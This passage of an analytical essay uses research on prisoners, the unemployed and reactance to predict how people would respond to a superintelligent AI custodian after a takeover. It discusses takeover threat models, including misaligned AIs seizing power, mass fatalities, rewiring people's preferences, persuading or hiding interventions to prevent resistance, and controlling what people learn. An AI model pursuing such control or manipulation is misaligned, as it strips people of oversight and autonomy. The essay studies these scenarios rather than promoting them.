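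These men were withdrawing from one thing to concentrate on another, though an officer who saw only that they kept to themselves might have concluded that they had given up. Russell Webster, who writes about drugs and crime, reports that in the English research, too, late-stage prisoners were less loyal to other prisoners and less hostile to staff than those at earlier stages.

### Other reasons prisoners might change

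The late group in Crewe and colleagues' study was on average 24 years older than the early group, and many people become calmer between 22 and 46 even outside prison. Jarman's finding suggests that the prisoners' youth partly explains the turmoil. Youth can't be the whole explanation, because the middle group was only eight years older than the early group and had already changed a great deal.

Late-stage prisoners were also closer to possible release. Their expectation of control may have risen as they moved to less secure prisons and their remaining years fell to single figures. Under the integrative model, this would make them more active. But people in the middle of a typical minimum term still had almost ten years to serve, so being close to release can't explain why they had begun to plan and study.

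The study probably missed many of the people who coped worst. Prison records showed that 191 people who met its criteria had moved to secure psychiatric hospitals at some point in their sentences, compared with 818 people in prison who met the criteria when the fieldwork began. Crewe and colleagues say their article therefore describes how those who cope manage to do so, not how everyone responds.

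The interviews may also make the change seem neater than it was. Life-sentenced prisoners eventually have to persuade a parole board that they are safe to release, so many have practised describing how they have grown. This would not explain why new prisoners, who had the same reason to make a good impression, described themselves as stuck.

Finally, these prisoners had a reason for their loss, which most people who lose a freedom do not. Those who admitted their guilt could see the sentence as a consequence of what they had done and use it to become better people. Someone who disputes the conviction can't easily do this and may mainly feel resentful and unjustly treated. A worker who lost her job because a mill closed has no offence to come to terms with.

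### What remains of the sequence

The field studies do not show that people always fight first and then give up. *Unemployment stress* found that order, but the Polish survey did not, even among people who had been out of work for less than a month. Early prisoners were angry and passive at the same time. Many later prisoners showed the reverse order, becoming more active as the years passed.

The evidence is better for the model's claim that people try when they expect their actions to work. The long-term unemployed felt they could no longer change their lives, and they made fewer plans. The later prisoners made more plans, and they had found areas of life where their actions made a difference. Effort and expected control went together in both studies, but neither shows which came first.

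This weaker version of the model doesn't predict when a person will stop resisting, or whether resistance will come first. It also has to specify what people expect to control, because a prisoner may have no hope of release this year but fully expect to pass an exam. If he stops fighting his sentence and starts studying, calling him simply active or passive leaves out that he has shifted his effort from one goal to another.

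The effects of losing control in one part of life also seem to spread to others only under some conditions. The unemployed Poles had fewer projects of any kind and were less willing to protest, which resembles the way passivity spread in Rigoli and colleagues' simulated rats. But the unemployed felt no less in control of politics than people with jobs did, and the later prisoners had taken up new activities despite having lost far more control. Perhaps the effects spread less when people can find something else that their effort reliably affects.

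### How the settings differ

Unemployment, hospitals and prisons all take away control over something important for longer than an experiment does. They differ in several ways that could affect whether people resist, give up or adapt:

| | Unemployment | Hospital stay | Long life sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **End date** | Unknown | Usually soon | Known minimum term, uncertain release |
| **Remaining small choices** | Many, if money allows | Few | Exercise, study, prayer, parts of the daily routine |
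| **Who took control, and why** | An employer, usually for business reasons | Medical staff, for the patient's health | A court, as punishment |
| **Company** | Often less than before | Staff, visitors and other patients | Other prisoners, some with similar sentences |
| **Material hardship** | Often serious | Care provided, but illness and pain | Food and shelter provided, few comforts |

An end date gives people something to wait for, and the prisoners used theirs to divide up the time. A job seeker has no such date and has to decide after every rejection whether to try again. This could make unemployment more wearing than prison, even though the unemployed are much freer. It could also keep job seekers hopeful, because the next application might succeed.

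Small choices seem to matter most when they produce lasting results. The early prisoners could choose between television programmes, but mainly watched to pass the time. The later ones chose courses or training programmes that produced visible results over months. A patient who can choose only when to wash also has some control, but perhaps not enough to give the day structure.

People may also accept a loss more easily if they see the authority behind it as legitimate. Patients normally agree to go into hospital, and many of the prisoners believed they deserved punishment. In both places, rules that seem arbitrary can still anger people who accept the authority as a whole. An unemployed person may have nobody in particular to accept or oppose, which may be one reason the Poles blamed such large and distant groups.

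Being around others in the same situation could lead people to accept it or to resist it. Some prisoners settled down after meeting others with long sentences, who could show them that it was possible to live that way. Unemployed people who become isolated have fewer such examples, and fewer people to protest with. People with the same grievance can also encourage each other to fight, and may keep fighting for longer than any of them would alone.

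The clearest difference between the prisoners and the unemployed is material hardship. The prisoners had food and shelter whatever they did, while people without work often have to worry about rent. The prisoners had less control over daily life than the unemployed but were more active in the long run. Having their basic needs met may have left them with more energy for other things. But the groups differ in too many ways to know, and researchers studied different questions in each group.

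All of these people might still have regained control. A patient expects to go home and a job seeker may find work. Crewe and colleagues left out the 60 or so prisoners in England and Wales whose sentences allow no possibility of release, because they thought living without that possibility would be a quite different experience.

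## Which response people would show under a superintelligent custodian

No superintelligent custodian exists, so no study has tested how people would respond to one. Any prediction has to draw on evidence from people who lost a job, a choice or their liberty to other people, and on small experiments with much weaker machines. Employers, governments and even prison officers need some cooperation from the people they restrict. A custodian with all decisive power would need none, so people who resisted it would lack the leverage that strikers, voters and prisoners have.

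### What custody might look like

*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises 12 possible futures from Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. In the *zookeeper* scenario, an all-powerful AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. Under a *benevolent dictator*, everybody knows that an AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people approve. A *protector god* promotes human happiness but intervenes only in ways that leave people feeling in control, and hides so well that many doubt it exists.

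These descriptions specify how people respond but not why. Reactance research suggests some explanations. People in the zoo presumably remember being free and have few choices left. The dictator's subjects may see a public benefit in the rules, as people do with smoking bans. Under the protector god, people don't know they have lost anything.

Writers on AI takeover disagree about whether there would be survivors to look after. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if AIs acting against their developers' intentions seized effectively all power, about half of the people then alive would die on average, with about a 25% chance of extinction. He stresses that this is very speculative.

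Greenblatt argues that the AIs might leave human survivors because sparing them would take so little. It would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they would eventually control, so even a slight motive might be enough. Greenblatt puts the chance of such a motive at perhaps 85%, while one reader who replied to him put it at no more than 10–15%.

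An AI with only a slight motive to keep people alive might not give them much of a life. Greenblatt mentions AIs that keep people in a shelter while industry boils the oceans, or that scan people's brains and run them as software. People in the shelter would have lost their homes and probably many of their friends. If they became passive, grief could explain it as well as loss of control could, just as hunger could explain the passivity in Marienthal.

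John Clark Levin, who replied to Greenblatt on the online forum LessWrong, thinks it is unlikely that billions would die and the rest live on. He argues that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight desperately, and would either defeat the AI in time or give it a reason to exterminate them. He gives a 29% chance that everyone dies or a tiny fraction survives in "zoo-like conditions", and a 63% chance that a superintelligence kills less than 1% of the population.

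If Levin is right, people's response affects whether custody begins at all. An AI would be most likely to keep large numbers of people alive if they couldn't threaten it or didn't try to. The survivors might then be unusually passive from the start.

### The argument for resistance and then helplessness

The integrative model predicts that people under a custodian would resist and later become helpless if the following are all true:

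1. They believe they have the freedom that the custodian takes.
2. They notice that it has gone.
3. They blame an agent for taking it.
4. They think they can get it back.
5. They try repeatedly and fail.
6. They find nothing else that meets the same need.

People would have reason to resist only if they had the freedom, noticed its loss, and hoped to regain it. They would have no reason to lose that hope unless they failed repeatedly. Blame is less essential, because Brehm thought accidents and shortages could also arouse reactance, but it gives people someone to be angry with.

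### Personal freedoms and control over the future

A custodian could take away personal freedoms, such as choosing where to live, whom to live with and what to do all day. Most adults use some of these freedoms every day and would quickly notice losing them. The custodian could also take away humanity's collective control over its future, including its laws, wars and use of resources, though few individuals have ever had much of that control.

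Suppose a voter has one chance in ten million of deciding a national election. If a custodian abolishes elections, she loses very little control over who governs, although humanity as a whole has lost all of its control. If she never thought her vote mattered, she has little reason to feel reactance under Brehm's conditions.

Some people would lose more than others. A head of government, a campaigner or a scientist may have had good reason to think their work affected the future. Other people may regard their country's freedom as their own, and people in experiments have reacted to threats against someone else's freedom. But the size of humanity's loss is a poor guide to how hard individuals would resist. A custodian that took over every parliament but left daily life alone might face less anger than one that told people where they could live.

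### Anger at a machine

People seem to be less angry at a machine than at a person for wronging someone else. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, reports eight studies that asked people about hiring decisions that discriminated against women. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm had made the decisions than when a person had, and less likely to hold the company responsible. Bigman and colleagues think this is because people find it hard to believe that an algorithm is motivated by prejudice. Participants were more outraged when the algorithm's programmers were men at a company known for sexism.

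In two of the experiments in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024), students on a video call invented ideas for a theme park while either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" watched them. The feed was an ordinary account that the researchers had set up. After a few minutes, the watcher complained that the students weren't producing enough ideas.

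Students who thought an AI was watching them criticised the surveillance more and performed worse than students who thought a person was watching. In two other experiments, where people remembered real surveillance or imagined working in a call centre, they felt less autonomy under an AI than under a person and were more inclined to resist.

Other findings point the opposite way. Raveendhran and Fast (2021), in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*, found in five experiments that people accepted tracking at work more readily when only technology did it, because they worried less about being judged and so felt freer. *Exploring Peoples' Perception of Autonomy and Reactance in Everyday AI Interactions* found that making people aware that a product used AI did not significantly affect their reactance (p = 0.21). Their reactance depended more on what the AI did, and was higher than average for social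 media filters and lower for navigation advice.

The purpose of the watching may explain part of this conflict. Schlund and Zitek found that people minded the AI less when it was meant to help them develop than when it was meant to evaluate them. In *Don't touch that dial*, an experiment on smart thermostats, people reported more anger (average ratings of 1.77 and 1.49) and had more negative thoughts when a change to their settings came without a justification than with one. A custodian that gave advice and reasons would therefore probably arouse less reactance than one that gave scores and orders.

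It is hard to say which of these results would apply to a superintelligence, because most of the proposed explanations assume that people think the machine is simple. Schlund and Zitek suggest that people feel constrained because they expect an algorithm to misread them. Van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025), in *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, similarly argue that workers' responses depend on whether surveillance strips their behaviour of its context. A superintelligence might understand people very well, which would remove this reason to resist. But people now excuse algorithms because they seem to have no motives, and an AI that had seized power would seem to have them.

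Today people can also blame the company behind the machine. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to the older GPT-4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 protest posts from 381 accounts. About 28% of the posts that mentioned losing a choice also made demands about rights, compared with 15% of the others. About half of the 31 posts with the most coercive language, such as "forced", made such demands.

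These figures show only that the two kinds of language went together, and the people who posted may not resemble other users. Still, the protest began within hours of the loss and had an obvious target, as reactance theory would predict. OpenAI restored the old model within days, so the episode can't show what the protesters would have done after months of failure. Many of these users called the AI a friend and were angry with the humans who had taken it away, which suggests that some people would not see a custodian as an opponent.

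### Hope, failure and substitutes

Laurin's experiments suggest that people who believe a loss is final may come to approve of it without resisting. A custodian could announce that its rule was permanent, and it would have the power to make that true, but people might not believe it. They have seen many laws like a new speed limit, but nobody has lived under a custodian, and rumours of a weakness could keep people hoping for years. Some might also hope to change the custodian's mind.

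Appeals to the custodian might work. Suppose it grants 60% of requests for a new home and moves 5% of the people who don't ask. Asking would then raise the chance of moving by 55 percentage points, which is more control than the tenant had over her heating in the earlier example. The custodian would hold all the power and could end this arrangement at any time, but until it did, people's actions would make a difference.

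The model depends on repeated failure, which is less likely when the loss is large. The man in Marienthal could write 130 applications because each one needed only a stamp and some time. An attempt to overthrow a superintelligence might be impossible to organise, or so dangerous that nobody tried twice. People would then have few failures of their own to learn from. According to Brehm and Self, they would make little or no effort if the task looked impossible from the start. People are therefore more likely to try, fail and slowly lose hope in smaller struggles, such as a long series of rejected requests to go home.

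Comfort might also protect people from helplessness, if a loss of control makes them passive only when they are under stress, as the rat research suggests. The prisoners serving life sentences, who had food and shelter, often became more active over the years.

Most people could probably find substitutes for a share in running the world, such as raising children, playing music, competing at chess or organising a village festival. Personal freedoms would be harder to replace, since a garden doesn't make up for being unable to see one's family. People whose satisfaction came from being needed, such as doctors and engineers, might find that the custodian did their old work better and that practising it had become a hobby.

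### Persuasion and voluntary delegation

A custodian might prevent resistance by persuading people through conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how persuasive current AI systems are. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat on an unrelated topic, and how much further AI moved it.

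| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's additional shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

When participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity, those who had talked to an AI also gave about 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to a professional fundraiser.

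The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were bad at detecting falsehoods.

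Among people who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers note that the real consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI. A custodian could talk to everyone every day and control what else they read.

The experiments differ from custody because the participants had volunteered to talk and nobody tried to persuade them to accept the loss of their own freedom. Someone who hated the custodian might refuse to listen. But facts presented patiently don't sound like orders, and forceful wording is one of the most reliable causes of reactance. A custodian that wanted people to accept its rule would have good reason to inform them, accurately or not, instead of commanding them.

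People might also hand over decisions without any persuasion. *Ruled by robots* (2024) cites earlier studies in which people were willing to give analytical tasks to an algorithm but reluctant to give it social ones, and especially reluctant to let it make moral decisions. This reluctance may be weaker in practice. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), researchers gave people recommendations on moral choices from either an AI or other people. People's mood changed by about the same amount in every group, and they found the task no harder when the advice came from an AI. The researchers had expected the advice to cause inner tension, especially when an AI explained its reasoning.

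Someone who lets an AI choose her investments still believes she could choose them herself. In Brehm's terms she has kept the freedom, so she has no reason to feel reactance. If the arrangement has become irreversible, she will find out only when she tries to choose for herself again.

### An abrupt takeover

If an AI seized power within a week, kept everyone fed, and took over government, travel and communications, conditions would be close to ideal for reactance. People would know what had taken their freedoms and which ones they had lost, and they would have used many of them all their lives.

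They are poor conditions for action, however. People would be frightened, unsure what was coming, and have little idea what might work. In Rosenberg and Siegel's study, people who felt uncertain showed no extra reactance to a controlling message. The new life-sentence prisoners, who were both angry and passive, may be the closest human comparison.

If people thought the AI could still lose, many would probably resist at first, then give up as its defences held. If they thought it had already won, anger would be common but organised resistance rare. Those who regained a tolerable daily life would mostly come to accept their situation or turn to other goals, while those kept in harsh conditions would be more likely to become helpless.

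How quickly people would adjust is very uncertain. Opinions of a new government or ban can soften within days of its start, but most prisoners remembered needing several years to come to terms with their sentence. People might get used to losing elections much faster than to losing their liberty.

### A gradual transfer of decisions

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could lose power without any takeover, through steps that could each look sensible to whoever took them. Firms that let AI make decisions would outcompete firms that insisted on human oversight. As AI replaced human workers, companies and governments would depend less on people and have less reason to serve them.

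In a milder version of this future, people would stay rich while their influence shrank. Kulveit and colleagues think economic growth could hide the change. They compare people's position to that of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and cultural ties have in some ways flourished with modern technology but who remain marginal within modern states. In a harsher version, people would struggle to get food and energy, so there would be no custodian in the sense used here.

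The order of events would make resistance difficult. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise, then collapse before AI has automated everything. People would be most comfortable while they still had the power to object, and by the time they had a strong personal reason to strike, employers would no longer need them.

If living standards kept rising, most people would probably resist very little. Visible losses, such as a wave of lay-offs, would cause outbursts, but few people would connect the losses with the larger change. Wortman and Brehm's sequence might begin only when people tried to take decisions back and repeatedly failed. Many people would first become passive because it was convenient, and would resist later, if at all.

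This prediction depends on the transfer continuing. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such accounts, points out that they share the assumption that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. Public anger could interrupt that progress. If the early lay-offs provoked enough anger, governments might slow the transfer while they still depended on voters and workers.

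### Custody with many small choices

A custodian might control everything decisive but let people choose their homes, friends, work and local rules. This arrangement resembles life under the benevolent dictator and gives people far more freedom than a prison does.

People in this position would probably stop trying to regain control over the future and work on things they could affect. They would seem resigned about politics but energetic in their own projects. If the later life-sentence prisoners are a guide, people's choices would need to have lasting results to prevent passivity. Building a house would probably protect them better than choosing between a thousand films.

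People's response would also depend on whether the custodian kept interfering. If it corrected every mistake in the house overnight, the builder's efforts would make no difference to the result, so by definition she would have no control over it. If losing control is enough by itself to make people helpless, a custodian could make them helpless just by helping them in this way.

The protector god would avoid this by hiding its corrections. In Glass and Singer's experiment, a button that students never pressed protected them from the effects of noise because they believed it worked. People who wrongly thought they ran their own world might likewise show neither reactance nor helplessness. If they discovered the truth, they would learn that many of their achievements had not been their own, and they could be angrier than if they had known all along.

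### People born into custody

People who had never governed themselves would not have the freedom in Brehm's sense, so reactance theory predicts that they would show little resistance to the custody itself. Kulveit and colleagues write that the modern Western idea of individual freedom as a central source of human flourishing would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many cultures through most of history. Children who grew up with a custodian might find their grandparents' grief over lost freedom equally hard to understand.

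People born under the custodian would still have the freedoms it allowed, and would probably defend them. A curfew might anger a 20-year-old who had never felt the lack of elections. They might also learn from books or relatives that humans once ruled themselves, and come to believe humans could do so again. That belief would give them a freedom to fight for, which is one reason a custodian might want to control what they learned about the past.

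Childhood experience could affect how people coped with later losses. Rats that could control shocks when young were still protected against helplessness as adults. Children raised under a custodian might be similarly resilient if their actions had real consequences, but they might give up at the first serious setback if the custodian met every need before they asked. No human study has tested an upbringing like this, so the comparison with rats is loose.

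If people have a basic need for autonomy, as Schumpe and Leander argue, those born into custody might feel that something was missing without knowing what. This unhappiness would be vaguer than reactance, and they could direct it at almost anything, including the custodian's sincere attempts to help them.

### Individuals and groups

Even if these predictions are right on average, people would differ. Some of the people serving life sentences settled within a few years of arriving, while others were still in turmoil, and people who usually blame themselves respond to failure differently from people who blame circumstances. In a population of eight billion, a response shown by only 1% would still involve 80 million people. A custodian would almost certainly face both resisters and helpless people at any given time, whatever the majority did.

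Groups can also keep fighting after individuals give up. In the earlier worked example, a person with eight past successes and two failures stopped trying after 17 further failures. If each member of a group made one attempt a month, each would give up after 17 months, so a group that recruited one such person every year would always have someone still trying. Recruits might lose confidence sooner if they had watched the others fail, but the group's stories and skills, and a sense of duty to members who had died, might also keep them trying.

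However, most successful movements had something their opponents needed. The GPT-4o protesters, for example, were customers. According to Kulveit and colleagues, even autocratic states have depended on their people's labour, taxes and cooperation. A custodian would not depend on anyone. AI could also make it harder for people to organise, by influencing what they believe or providing the companionship they would otherwise seek from each other. A resistance movement might still survive for generations because it gave its members an identity and a purpose, but it might never threaten the custodian.

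A more fundamental objection is that a custodian might change people's preferences directly. Redwood Research's estimate of deaths includes outcomes in which an AI rewires people's brains without their consent so that they approve of it. Reactance, helplessness and acceptance are ways people cope with what happens to them. If the custodian could choose how people responded, a calm population would be evidence only of what the custodian wanted, and theories based on unaltered people could not predict the response.

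### What each response would mean for wellbeing

Resistance would be stressful and possibly dangerous, and it could take years that people might have spent on something else. It could also give them companions and a sense of purpose. Even a small chance of success, if it was real, might justify resisting, because so many people's futures would depend on the outcome. If there was no chance, Wortman and Brehm's warning would apply, and resisting might be harder on people than accepting defeat.

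Helplessness would probably be the worst response for the people who had it. They would be low or anxious, and would miss chances to improve the parts of life they could still affect. A helpless person might not ask for a different home even if the custodian granted most requests. A custodian that cared about people would have to look for needs they had stopped expressing, and it could learn very little about those needs from seeing that people were fed and the streets were calm.

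People who put their effort into other goals could live well in most respects, with friends, skills and projects, and still think humanity had lost something important. Occasional sadness about that loss would not mean they had adapted badly.

Rationalization would feel better. If feelings are all that matter, contented people under a kind custodian might be doing better than most people do today. If other things matter too, they could be missing a great deal, like the contented prisoner. Their contentment would also make them less likely to notice an opportunity to regain their freedom.

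The prisoner whose guard unlocked the door could show what he wanted by spending some time outside. People under a custodian could take a similar test only if the custodian returned some real power to them, gave them enough time to learn how to use it, and let them keep it.
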